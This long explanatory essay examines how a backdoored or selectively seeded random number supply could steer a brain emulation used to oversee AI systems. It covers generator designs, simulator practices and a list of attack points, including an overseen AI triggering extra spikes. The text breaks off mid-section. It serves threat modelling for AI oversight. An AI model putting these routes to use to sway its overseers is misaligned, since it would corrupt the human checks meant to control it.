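# Backdoored random numbers as a way to steer brain emulations, and how to prevent it

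## Brain emulations, overseers and random numbers

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal dynamics, not only its outward behaviour. Real neurons and synapses are noisy, so a realistic emulation needs random numbers to reproduce that noise. Whoever supplies those numbers might be able to influence what the emulated person thinks and decides. This matters most if the emulated person supervises AI systems and one of those systems built the emulation software. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the threat is inferred from work on neural simulation, cryptography and attacks on machine learning.

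The usual definition of emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also matches the causal steps that produce them. Formally, a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with a rule F simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the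 model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation of that person would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

Small differences grow in a chaotic system, and even three neurons can be chaotic, so no emulation will track its original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's course is then indistinguishable from one that the original might have taken. Under this standard, two runs with different noise can end in different decisions and both count as faithful, even if someone deliberately chose the noise in one of them.

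### Why an overseer, and who would build it

An emulation of a trusted person would have that person's values and expertise, and it could be copied many times. One proposal is therefore to emulate a few trusted people and have the copies check the work of AI systems once those systems outnumber and outpace human reviewers. Each copy is an emulated overseer, and the system it checks is the overseen AI. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, recalls in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he took up the subject mainly to limit the harms of advanced AI. He has since become less certain that emulation would help, given how fast AI is advancing.

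A working emulation needs a great deal of software. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain emulator joined to a simulated or robotic body, a simulated environment if the body is virtual, and an outer program that allocates computing power, collects diagnostics and handles security. AI systems would probably write most of this. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing a securities filing by the AI company Anthropic, that the company's own model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of its September code contributions. A laboratory that worked this way would have to make a deliberate effort to keep its models from writing the simulator's code, including the models that the emulated overseer was meant to judge.

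### Where emulation stands

To emulate a brain, researchers need recordings of its activity, a map of its wiring and a running model that fits both. All three exist only in part, and mostly for very small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron detail. The most complete recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is a cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007 percent of the whole brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

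The past year has brought progress in mapping brain wiring and in running larger simulations. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The same month, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported running a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the full human count, on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. The team derived the wiring from MRI scans, which cannot resolve single synapses, so the model matches a human brain in size but does not reproduce any particular person's. It therefore falls short of the minimum in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the 2025 report, which requires an accurate synapse-level map.

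Claims about smaller animals need the same care. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons that steers a virtual body towards food and stops to groom. The company had announced it as an "uploaded" fly, though by its own account plasticity, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made the same kind of fly body walk using a roundworm's wiring, which they linked to the body with deep reinforcement learning. If a worm's wiring can make a fly's body walk, convincing behaviour is weak evidence that a model is a faithful copy. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the company's model was not a full copy of a fly.

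*Building Brains on a Computer* expects the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a functional digital twin of the human brain twenty years away. In November, Stanford announced a project to build such a twin, trained on five years of data that its scientists have yet to collect. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether the project is feasible or useful. According to a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, summarised in The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the main obstacle is now measurement rather than computing power, because nobody can observe one living brain closely or often enough to fill in the model.

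### Too late and too expensive?

Some people who take emulation seriously still think it will not matter for AI safety, partly because they expect it to arrive after the dangerous period is over. Without help from human-level AI, a human emulation looks unlikely before the mid-2040s, and even then it might run for only a few seconds of simulated time. Human-level AI would speed up the analysis but not the chemistry. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments on how synapses change. Researchers would also have to emulate a mouse before a human, then slice, stain and image an entire human brain, which would occupy about 16,000 microscopes for a year. The sequence might take six months if everything worked the first time, but more than a year is more likely, and several years is quite possible.

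The other part is money. Zanichelli and colleagues put the memory for a human-scale model at one to three petabytes. An H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the brain's state alone would fill 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Allowing for uncertainty, the sceptics estimate that a mind running at up to five times human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. With 20,000 chips, an hour of emulated thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

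Sceptics also doubt that an emulation could be trusted. Drugs and small genetic differences alter how people think, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave like someone drunk or ill. Engineers can inspect a language model's internals more easily than a brain's, and living people with good tools can already supervise AI.

Cost is a weaker objection when emulations serve as overseers. The comparison with wages assumes that they would do bulk work, but an overseer makes a limited number of judgements. At $40,000 an hour, ten minutes on one question costs about $6,700, which is very little if the question is whether to release a dangerous system. An emulation can also be restored to a saved state and given the same question again, which is impossible with a living reviewer.

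The objection about timing is harder to answer. The case for emulations depends on a long slowdown in AI development. One sceptic guesses that there is only a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle, and then a 10 percent chance that the world could agree on a pause, which makes 1 percent for both. A defender might well choose higher numbers, but without such a pause the objection stands. If emulations arrive only once AI can do most of the research, AI systems will have traced the neurons, worked out the learning rules and written the simulator. This is a problem for anyone who still hopes to use emulations as overseers at that point, because the later they arrive, the more likely it is that they were built by the AI they are meant to oversee.

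### Generators, seeds and draws

A pseudorandom number generator, or generator for short, is an algorithm that turns a short starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The seed determines the whole sequence. A draw is one number from the sequence, used for example to determine whether a synapse releases its chemical transmitter.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, give the formula behind many popular generators:

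X(n+1) = (a·X(n) + c) mod m

"Mod m" means the remainder after division by m, and the seed is X(0). In an example with a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, which is far too small for real use, a seed of 7 gives a first number of 6, the remainder of 38 divided by 16. Feeding each result back in gives 1, then 8, then 11. Dividing each number by 16 turns it into a draw, and a synapse releases transmitter whenever its draw is below 0.4.

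| Seed | First four numbers | Draws | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6, 1, 8, 11 | 0.375, 0.063, 0.500, 0.688 | yes, yes, no, no |
| 8 | 11, 10, 5, 12 | 0.688, 0.625, 0.313, 0.750 | no, no, yes, no |
| 9 | 0, 3, 2, 13 | 0.000, 0.188, 0.125, 0.813 | yes, yes, yes, no |

The default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, applies the same formula to a 128-bit number and then scrambles the result. Two copies with the same seed still give the same sequence.

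Someone could interfere with even this toy in three ways: prediction, selection and substitution. Prediction means knowing the coming draws and choosing inputs or timing to exploit them. Someone who knew the formula and saw the 6 could work out that 1, 8 and 11 were next. Selection means choosing among honest seeds or runs for the outcome they produce. Someone who wanted three releases in a row could pick seed 9. Substitution means replacing or biasing individual draws. For example, changing the third number under seed 7 from 8 to 5 would make a silent synapse release its transmitter.

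### What the draws have to satisfy

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap discussed noise in reply to critics who held that a deterministic computer could never reproduce an indeterministic brain. They granted that chance may play a part in the nervous system. Some processes in synapses and gene regulation involve so few molecules that a single random encounter can decide the result, and noise can help a sensory system pick up a faint signal. But they saw no reason why the noise had to be truly random. They thought the computer could use a random number generator that runs for a very long time before repeating itself, or an attached physical device that draws its numbers from quantum events. They concluded that randomness was highly unlikely to be a major obstacle, and rated it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need true randomness.

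That conclusion still looks right for the question they asked, which was whether artificial noise is statistically good enough to stand in for the brain's own. But good statistics don't protect against a hostile supplier. Dahiya and colleagues altered one bit in every 64 that a generator produced. The change made a standard safety check on machine-learning models misjudge their robustness by a factor of up to 81, yet the altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency. In the toy example, the generator doesn't even need to be altered. Seed 9 gives exactly the numbers the formula should produce, and they are a problem only because somebody chose that seed for its effect.

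The security requirement therefore covers people and programs as well as numbers. No one with a stake in the effect of the draws may choose them or know them in advance. An overseen AI seeking approval for a request clearly has such a stake, and the company that trained it might too.

Cryptographers have studied hostile generators most closely, but their main concern is secrecy. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) explains that a secure generator's output should look uniformly random to any attacker with realistic computing power, and that a backdoor, a hidden property that lets the holder of a secret predict or control the output, destroys that guarantee. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator dropped from the US standard in 2014. Someone making an encryption key does not mind which key comes out, as long as nobody else learns it. But an emulated overseer's draws help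 to determine its decisions, so they must be independent of the outcome that any interested party wants, and even a secret seed can fail that test. The draws need not stay secret forever, though. As in a lottery, everyone may see the numbers after the draw, provided that no ticket-holder picked them or knew them beforehand.

Searches turn up papers on related problems, such as backdoored generators in cryptography and tampered noise in machine learning, but none on the noise supply of a brain emulation as a route of attack. The roadmap lists backups, firewalls, error detection and encryption as examples of the outer program's security duties. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) is the closest earlier work, and it ties the risks of emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg worry mainly that emulation is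 more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. They also argue that openness makes emulation safer if its computers can be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if they cannot, and they lean tentatively towards open-source code. Open code would partly help protect the noise supply. Outsiders could read the generator and check its formula, but they could not tell from the code alone how many seeds somebody had tried before choosing one.

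## Where a brain simulation uses random numbers

Most noisy brain models with published code generate and use random numbers in much the same way. The user sets a seed or leaves it at a default. A generator turns the seed into raw bits, and the program rescales these into a uniform random number between 0 and 1. If the model needs a number from another distribution, such as a random waiting time, another formula converts the uniform number. The program then uses the result to determine the outcome of a biological event, such as whether a synapse releases its transmitter.

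### One spike at one synapse

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses. At each synapse, the spike may cause a vesicle, a tiny packet of transmitter, to empty onto the next neuron, but often it doesn't. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) gives a release probability for synapses between one type of large cortical neuron of about 50 percent in a slice of tissue and about 10 percent in a living brain. Its simulation covers a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Each synapse follows the stochastic Tsodyks–Markram model, which describes how recent use changes a synapse's response to the next spike.

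When a spike arrives at time t, the program updates the release probability U:

U(t) = U(t₀)·e^(−(t−t₀)/τ_fac) + U_SE·(1 − U(t₀)·e^(−(t−t₀)/τ_fac))

Here t₀ is the time of the previous spike, and U_SE is the release probability of a synapse that has rested for a long time. Each spike raises U for a while, and τ_fac sets how quickly the effect fades. The synapse also needs a vesicle to release. In the simplest version it holds one at most, and after a release the site stays empty for a random time. The chance that it is still empty when the next spike arrives is:

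P_empty = e^(−(t−t₀)/τ_dep)

A larger τ_dep means a slower refill.

Suppose that U_SE is 0.3, τ_fac is 50 milliseconds and τ_dep is 100 milliseconds. The last spike came 20 milliseconds ago, when U was 0.3, and it emptied the site. The old U has since decayed to 0.3·e^(−0.4) = 0.201, so the new U is 0.201 + 0.3·0.799 = 0.441. The site is still empty with probability e^(−0.2) = 0.819, so the chance that it has refilled is 0.181. The program draws a random number, and the site has refilled if the number is below 0.181. If so, the program draws another, and the vesicle empties if that number is below 0.441. The chance of a release is therefore 0.181 × 0.441, or about 8 percent.

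The toy generator from the previous section can supply the draws. Seed 9 gives 0.000 and then 0.188, so the site refills and the vesicle empties. Seed 7 gives 0.375, so the site stays empty and the spike has no effect on the next neuron.

The step that decides whether a synapse activates can be a single line of code. *ProbUDFsyn.mod* (Ramaswamy, 2009), a synapse file written at the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, multiplies the chance that a vesicle is available by the chance that it empties, and activates the synapse if one random draw is below the product. McDonnell, Mohan and Stricker (2013), in *Mathematical analysis and algorithms for efficiently and accurately implementing stochastic simulations*, point out that a vesicle is either there or not, and that once there it must stay until the synapse releases it. Programs that use shortcuts of this kind can badly miscount releases if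 they lose track of this.

Two correct programs can also draw random numbers differently. One may draw at every spike to decide whether an empty site has refilled, while the other draws the refill time once, when release occurs. McDonnell and colleagues prove that both methods give the same statistics if refill times follow the usual exponential distribution. But the programs use random numbers at different rates, so the same seed would produce different runs.

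A faulty draw can go unnoticed for a long time. A later editor of Ramaswamy's file found a line, apparently inherited from another group, that could return whatever number was in memory instead of a fresh draw. The editor guessed that it had sometimes worked because the leftover number was an earlier draw. The file's comments are also inconsistent about the distribution, since one specifies a uniform number and another an exponential one. If a program compared an exponential number (with a mean of 1) with a release probability of 0.5, the synapse would release only 39 percent of the time and would look like a normal but weaker synapse.

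A faithful emulation will probably have to keep its randomness, even though a programmer could avoid these problems by replacing random draws with averages. Nolte and colleagues also used a deterministic synapse, in which every spike releases a calculated fraction of the available transmitter. It matches the stochastic version only in the limit of infinitely many vesicles, and real synapses often have very few. McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which the averaged model underestimated how often the receiving neuron fired.

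### Other events that use draws

Synapses in the rat model also release vesicles spontaneously, without a spike. The program draws a random time for each of these events and then treats the event as if a spike had arrived. In 1,137 of the neurons, potassium channels open and close at random, and the program draws how many switch state. It also injects a slightly noisy current into every neuron to represent influences the model leaves out.

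Nolte and colleagues gave each synapse two random number generators, one for release after a spike and one for spontaneous release, or about 73 million for the synapses alone. An earlier version of their software used a single seed for all the generators. They added separate seeds for each type of noise, so that a researcher can change the ion channels' noise without changing anything else. A supplier with access to those settings could do the same. Synaptic release would be the obvious target, because it affects activity in this model more than the other sources of noise.

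Models with several vesicles per synapse need more random draws. NEST, a widely used simulator for large networks, includes a model called *quantal_stp_synapse* in which each spike activates a random number of release sites, drawn from a binomial distribution. *Quantifying Repetitive Transmission at Chemical Synapses* describes a version in which the size of the response to each vesicle also varies randomly.

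Two further uses of random numbers would shrink in a full emulation. Modellers usually simulate only a piece of brain, so they feed it random background spikes in place of the missing parts. A whole brain would supply most of that background itself. Modellers also choose many connections, connection strengths and delays at random when they build the network. With a good scan to supply the wiring, they would need random choices only where the scan had gaps, but whoever filled those gaps would be making permanent changes to the emulated person.

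### Stateful and counter-based generators

The toy generator computes each number from the one before. Such a generator has a state, s, which it updates by a fixed rule, s(n+1) = f(s(n)). The Mersenne Twister, introduced in 1998 and still very common in scientific software, works this way. Its state consists of 624 32-bit numbers and a marker for the current position, about 2.5 kilobytes.

This design is awkward on a machine with thousands of processors, since each needs its own state and has to work through the sequence in order. In 2011 Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, in *Parallel Random Numbers*, proposed counter-based generators, which compute the nth number directly from n and a key k:

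x(n) = b_k(n)

The function b scrambles its input so thoroughly that neighbouring values of n give outputs with no visible relation. Philox, their fastest design for graphics chips, does this mainly by multiplication. It splits the input into halves L and R and multiplies R by a fixed constant M. The low half of the product becomes the new L, and the high half, combined bit by bit with the key and the old L, becomes the new R. The recommended version repeats this ten times and needs only 24 bytes for its key and counter. A related design, Threefry, uses additions and bit rotations instead. According to *Randompack* (2026), both are now the default in several systems.

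The difference matters as soon as two runs differ by a single spike. Suppose synapses A and B share the toy generator with seed 7, and each releases when its draw is below 0.4. In the first run, spikes arrive in the order A, B, A, B. The second run has the same spikes, plus an extra one that reaches A at the start.

| Draw | 0.375 | 0.063 | 0.500 | 0.688 | 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | A releases | B releases | A does not | B does not | not used |
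| With the extra spike | A releases (extra) | A releases | B does not | A does not | B does not |

B released transmitter at its first spike in the original run and now fails to, although nothing about B has changed. The extra spike took a number from the shared stream, so every later event received a different number. The makers of NEURON, a simulator for detailed neuron models, give a similar example with two artificial spike sources sharing one random number generator. When they delayed the start of one source by five milliseconds, the other source's second spike moved from 10.1 to 17.3 milliseconds. Once each source had its own stream, delaying one did not change the other.

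Giving each synapse its own random stream confines the disturbance to that synapse but does not remove it. Nolte and colleagues note that an extra or missing spike still shifts the synapse's sequence and can change the outcome of its next spike. To remove the disturbance completely, the program must label each draw by synapse and time step. Salmon and colleagues suggest joining an object's number and the current time to form the counter. A synapse's draw at 130 milliseconds is then the same whether or not the synapse received a spike at 120 milliseconds.

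A counter-based generator does not guarantee this by itself. The streams in NEURON's *nrnran123.h* use Philox, but by default each stream's position advances as numbers are drawn, so an extra spike still shifts that stream's later draws. A function in the same file lets the program set the position directly, and a programmer could use the time step. The position has 32 bits, so with steps of 0.1 milliseconds the noise would repeat after about five days of simulated time, unless the program changed another part of the label.

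Labelled draws also make prediction easier. Anyone with the key can compute what a given synapse will draw at noon tomorrow without simulating anything in between. With a shared stateful stream, they would also have to work out how many numbers every other neuron will use before then. Labelled draws help auditors too, who can check a suspicious release with a single calculation.

### Is Philox secure?

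Salmon and Moraes, who designed Philox and Threefry, state that these generators are "not suitable for use in cryptography or security" in *Random123*, the software library that contains both. NEST's documentation nevertheless describes them as "cryptographic generators", and a comment in NEURON's code calls Philox's output "almost cryptographic quality".

Philox passed every test in a demanding statistical suite, but a cryptographic generator must also keep its key hidden from anyone who studies the output. Salmon and colleagues gave up that protection for speed. In Threefry, for example, they cut a cipher's 72 rounds of scrambling to 20 and simplified how the key enters. A program that only needs statistically good noise doesn't need that protection, but an engineer who relied on NEST's description might wrongly assume that nobody could work out future draws from past ones.

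A stronger generator isn't necessarily slow on ordinary processors. In the 2011 tests, the standard cipher AES took 1.7 processor cycles per byte on a chip with built-in support for it, slightly faster than the Mersenne Twister at 2.0. But on an Nvidia graphics chip of the time, Philox produced 145 gigabytes a second, while the full Threefish cipher, from which Threefry derives, produced only 15. A large emulation would probably run on similar hardware, so its builders would have a real reason to choose the weaker generator for its speed.

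### What simulators do in practice

A NEST user sets a single seed between 1 and 2³¹ − 1, and the program derives a separate seed from it for each parallel stream. That allows about 2.1 billion different noise sequences, however large the brain, and a computer could test every one of them against a few observed draws. If the user sets no seed, NEST uses the same built-in one each time. Its developers remind users to set a seed because repeated runs would otherwise not be independent. If someone forgot to set one for an emulated overseer, anyone with a copy of the software could also predict its random draws.

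| Simulator | Usual generator | Who shares a stream | What can change the draws despite the same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEST | Mersenne Twister (64-bit) | All neurons assigned to one virtual process | Compiler, C++ library, number of virtual processes |
| NEURON | Philox for its Random123 streams | Only the components that the modeller gives the same stream | The way the modeller assigns stream labels |
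| Brian | Mersenne Twister | In general, the whole simulation | Software version and the kind of code Brian generates |

Brian's *Random numbers* explains that all randomness in this Python-based simulator, from wiring to noisy currents, comes from two functions, one for uniform and one for normally distributed numbers. Some versions of the code generate numbers in batches and keep them in memory until they are used. If a user resets the seed through the underlying numerical library, the simulation still uses up the old batch first. Someone with access to that memory could read the next draws or, with write access, replace them.

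NEST uses the C++ standard library to turn raw random numbers into bell-curve, binomial and other distributions. Different libraries use different formulas for this, and two common compilers, GCC and Clang, come with different libraries. Runs with the same seed and generator can therefore differ in detail depending on the compiler. A supplier could also alter the conversion without touching the generator.

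Other scientific software has the same problem. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that seeding the Mersenne Twister with 42 gave a first number of 0.639 in Python's own module, 0.375 in NumPy's older interface and 0.882 in PyTorch. Copying the generator's full state instead of the seed made Python's and NumPy's decimal numbers match, but PyTorch's still differed. In a direct comparison using the Philox generator, NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow all failed to reproduce the designers' reference sequence. TensorFlow skipped some of the numbers, and PyTorch began with the second. A mismatch between two runs is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless both used exactly the same software, and a dishonest supplier could blame the compiler for a discrepancy that tampering caused.

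Neuromorphic computers, whose hardware imitates networks of neurons, have their own generators. SpiNNaker, a machine developed in Manchester, runs them as software on its many small processors. *random.c File Reference* (Hopkins, 2014) lists two families, WELL1024a and KISS, along with routines that convert their output. The exponential routine uses 5.2 uniform numbers on average for each result, and the Poisson routine multiplies uniform numbers together until the product falls below a threshold. Both can therefore use a different number of uniform numbers for each result. The standard start-up function for WELL1024a picks a new random seed each time it runs, so repeating a run requires having saved the generator's state.

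Neural Loop's *Loihi* lists random synaptic noise as a feature of the neuron model built into Intel's Loihi chip. Users cannot assume that a chip's randomness is good. *Assessing a neuromorphic platform for use in scientific stochastic sampling* (2021) ran a well-understood random process on a board of eight Loihi chips and measured how closely the samples matched the theory.

### How many draws a brain would need

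NEST's developers have estimated the demand for a simulation on the scale of the human brain. They assume ten million parallel streams. Each neuron receives two random background inputs per time step of 0.1 milliseconds, and each input takes about two uniform numbers, so a neuron uses four per step. Over 100 simulated seconds, or a million steps, they arrive at 4 × 10¹⁰ numbers per stream. (Their documentation gives 1,000 neurons per stream, but the arithmetic needs 10,000, which also gives their total of 10¹¹ neurons.) The demand per simulated second is then:

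10⁷ × 4 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 100 = 4 × 10¹⁵ draws

All of these random numbers go to background input, which a complete brain would mostly produce for itself. Counting synapses gives a lower figure. If each of 100 trillion synapses received one spike a second and used one or two draws per spike, neurotransmitter release alone would take 1 to 2 × 10¹⁴ draws a second. The true number depends on firing rates and on how much ion-channel noise the model includes.

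At four bytes per draw, NEST's figure comes to 16 petabytes per simulated second, several times the one to three petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues allow for the emulation's entire memory. Even the lower estimate is at least 0.4 petabytes per simulated second. Nobody could keep a full record of the draws for long or read through it. Reviewers would have to save the seed, the software and the inputs, and recompute the draws they wanted to check.

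### Where a supplier could interfere

A supplier who controlled part of this path could interfere at any of these points:

- Seed: choose it for its effect, or leave a known default in place.
- Seed expansion: derive the separate streams in a way that ignores most of the user's seed, so that only a few noise sequences are possible.
- Generator: install one with a backdoor, or weaken an honest one. The number of scrambling rounds in Random123 is adjustable, and its authors warn that too few can make a generator "perhaps catastrophically poor".
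- Labels: give two synapses the same key and counter, so that they always receive the same draws and tend to release together.
- Storage: read or overwrite numbers that are waiting in memory.
- Conversion: bend the distribution after the generator has done its work, in the program itself or in a library that the compiler adds.
- Comparison: change the release probability or the test that uses it, which alters the outcome even when every draw is honest.
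- Saving and restoring: bring back the brain's state with an old generator state, so that noise the supplier has already seen comes round again, or with a new seed of the supplier's choice.
- Inputs: send the emulation a message that causes an extra spike. In a shared stateful stream this changes which draw every later event receives, and an overseen AI could do it without any access to the generator. To choose the effect, it would also need to know the coming draws and have a good model of the emulated brain.

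## How much random draws change a simulated brain's activity and choices

Changing the random seed makes the activity of a simulated piece of cortex diverge within a fraction of a second. People's decisions are much steadier. Someone who hears the same simple question twice usually gives the same answer, even though their brain is never in exactly the same state. Whoever supplies the random draws can therefore change which neurons fire at a given moment far more easily than what the emulated person decides.

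### Two runs from the same saved state

Nolte and colleagues tested the effect of the draws directly on their model of rat cortex. They let the model run, saved its complete state and resumed it twice, with the same history but different seeds. They did this from 40 saved states. In each pair of runs they compared every neuron's membrane potential, the voltage across the cell's outer membrane:

RMSD(t) = √(mean of (V₁ − V₂)² in a short window around time t)

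V₁ and V₂ are the neuron's voltages in the two runs, and RMSD stands for root-mean-square deviation. Averaged over all the neurons, it begins at zero, because the runs begin identically. It levels off at RMSD∞, the typical difference between runs that never had a state in common. The resumed runs passed half of that final difference within 20 milliseconds. A similarity score shows how quickly they lost their likeness:

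s(t) = 1 − RMSD(t) / RMSD∞

For the first 40 milliseconds, s fell roughly as e^(−t/22.7), with t in milliseconds. The two runs remained slightly similar for about 400 milliseconds, after which they differed as much as any two unrelated runs.

The team then switched off different kinds of noise. With only random failures of synaptic release left, the runs diverged about as they had with all the noise on. They diverged much more slowly with only ion-channel noise or only the noisy current. The team estimates that any further source of noise would have to move the voltage at the cell body by about one millivolt to speed up the divergence that synapses already cause. The model may understate the effect of ion-channel noise because few of its neurons have random ion channels. But the final distance between runs hardly depended on which noise was on, so a supplier who controlled only a minor source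 could still change the network's course, though a little later.

A larger network did not seem to average out the noise. When the team surrounded the circuit with six others like it, about 220,000 neurons in all, the speed of divergence barely changed. Making the activity more or less synchronised also had little effect on that speed. Nobody has repeated the test at anything near the size of a human brain, though.

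### One extra spike

Nolte and colleagues tested whether the circuit was chaotic without fresh noise. They gave both runs the same sequence of random numbers but, in one run, added a single spike to one neuron 0.1 milliseconds after the restart. They tried this with 20 different neurons. The runs still separated quickly, though more slowly than with fresh noise.

The team also tried an even smaller disturbance, giving every neuron a current pulse of one picoampere (a trillionth of an ampere) for 0.1 milliseconds. They chose the pulse to have almost no effect on any single cell. On average, it changed the spike times of only 108 neurons, mostly by less than 0.05 milliseconds, and about three neurons gained or lost a spike. The network still ended up on a completely different path, as it had after the larger disturbance.

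The extra spike also shifted later random draws at the synapses it reached, which might have exaggerated the divergence. The team repeated the test with the deterministic synapse, and the runs diverged in much the same way.

To find out how much of the difference came directly from the noise and how much from the network passing it on, they used a control they call decoupled replay. They recorded every spike in one run, cut the connections between the neurons, and then fed the recorded spikes to each neuron's synapses at the original times. A neuron could still fire differently because of its own noise, but that change would not reach any other neuron.

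With the noise on, the voltages still separated quickly but stayed closer together than in the connected network. An extra spike or a current pulse caused only a small disturbance that soon faded when the noise was off. The large differences in the full model therefore required both synaptic noise, which kept disturbing the neurons, and the connected network, which amplified each disturbance.

### What a new seed leaves unchanged

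In the same simulations, changing the random seed affected the timing of neurons' spikes much more than their number. Nolte and colleagues counted each neuron's spikes over one second in 40 independent runs and divided the variance of the count by its mean, a ratio called the Fano factor. It equals 1 for a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a steady average rate. For most neurons the ratio was far below 1, especially for those that fired often. If a neuron averages 16 spikes a second, a Poisson process would give a standard deviation of 4 spikes, whereas a Fano factor of 0.25 would give 2.

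Sensory input made the timing of spikes more reliable. The team fed the model spikes that other researchers had recorded in a rat's thalamus, which relays touch signals, while moving the animal's whiskers. The input was the same in every run, but the synapses that received it were as noisy as the rest. Some neurons then fired at the same times, to within milliseconds, in run after run. For some neurons, the variation added by the network briefly fell to zero.

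This happened even though the thalamus supplied only 7 percent of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 of the cortex, and an even smaller share in the two layers below. When the team replaced the rest of the network's response with recorded background activity, most of the reliability disappeared. The connections that amplify noise in an idle circuit also pass on and strengthen signals.

Activity stayed chaotic during the stimulus. Runs resumed from the same state drifted apart about as fast as before, until they were only as alike as any two responses to that stimulus. But those responses had a lot in common, so a decision that depends on average firing rates, or on spikes that the evidence drives strongly, could come out the same in both runs.

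Models fitted to individual people show a similar contrast. *Adolescent maturation of cortical excitation-inhibition ratio based on individualized biophysical network modeling* (2025) used such models to estimate the balance between excitation and inhibition in each region of a young person's brain. When the researchers repeated the fitting with a different noise sequence, agreement between the two sets of individual estimates averaged only 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they kept the fitted models and changed only the noise in the final simulations, agreement was 0.81. The effects of age across the whole group remained. These are coarse models of brain regions, but the result suggests that a seed used while building an emulation could have a lasting effect on the emulated person.

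None of these models makes decisions, so evidence about choices has to come from people and animals. The rat circuit simulates a small piece of a two-week-old rat's cortex, without the rest of the brain that would turn its activity into a choice.

### How much of human choice is noise

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, asked 63 people to make a long series of uncertain judgements. In each trial, a person saw between 2 and 16 tilted striped patterns, or "cards", at about three a second, and had to say which of two or three decks they came from. Each deck favoured a certain tilt, but the decks' ranges of tilts overlapped a lot. An ideal observer would work out how strongly each card supported each deck, add up the support and choose the deck with the highest total.

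People did worse than that. Noise could have entered when they saw the cards, when they weighed and added up the evidence, or when they picked the answer. The variability grew with each card, which ruled out the final pick as the main cause, because noise in that step should be the same after 2 cards as after 16.

A second experiment tested eyesight. In half the trials, a tone signaled that people should judge only the last card, and they could detect a tilt of about 2.4 degrees. Poor eyesight could explain their errors in the main task only if that threshold were about 21 degrees. When the researchers fitted all three kinds of noise together, the middle stage accounted for 89 percent of the variability in the first experiment and 96 percent in the second. They calculated that noise at this stage alone would make people's answers differ from the ideal observer's in about 13 percent of choices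 in the first experiment and 16 percent in the second.

*Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, raises the possibility that some of these errors come from deterministic calculations rather than randomness. For example, someone who always gave too much weight to the latest card would make errors that looked random to a researcher who did not know about the habit. The third experiment tested for this by repeating each sequence of cards later without telling the participants. A fixed habit would produce the same answer both times. About a third of the suboptimality came from consistent biases, including a tendency to favour recent cards. The other two-thirds had no consistent pattern.

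Earlier researchers had often attributed the noise to the evidence itself, as Brunton and colleagues did in 2013 with a task in which the subject compares two streams of clicks. Drugowitsch and colleagues object that this task cannot distinguish mishearing a click from hearing it correctly but adding it up badly. The distinction matters less for an emulation, because both kinds of noise would arise in simulated neurons and so depend on the random draws. Only variation in the clicks themselves would come from outside the emulation.

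Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, used repetition to study a different kind of choice. Their 65 participants chose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The experimenters dictated the first four plays of each game, and then the participant chose freely. Without the participants knowing, the experimenters repeated every game several minutes later with the same four plays and the same results.

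If a person picks the worse-looking machine with probability p, and the noise is independent each time, the two choices should differ with probability:

P(different) = 2p(1 − p)

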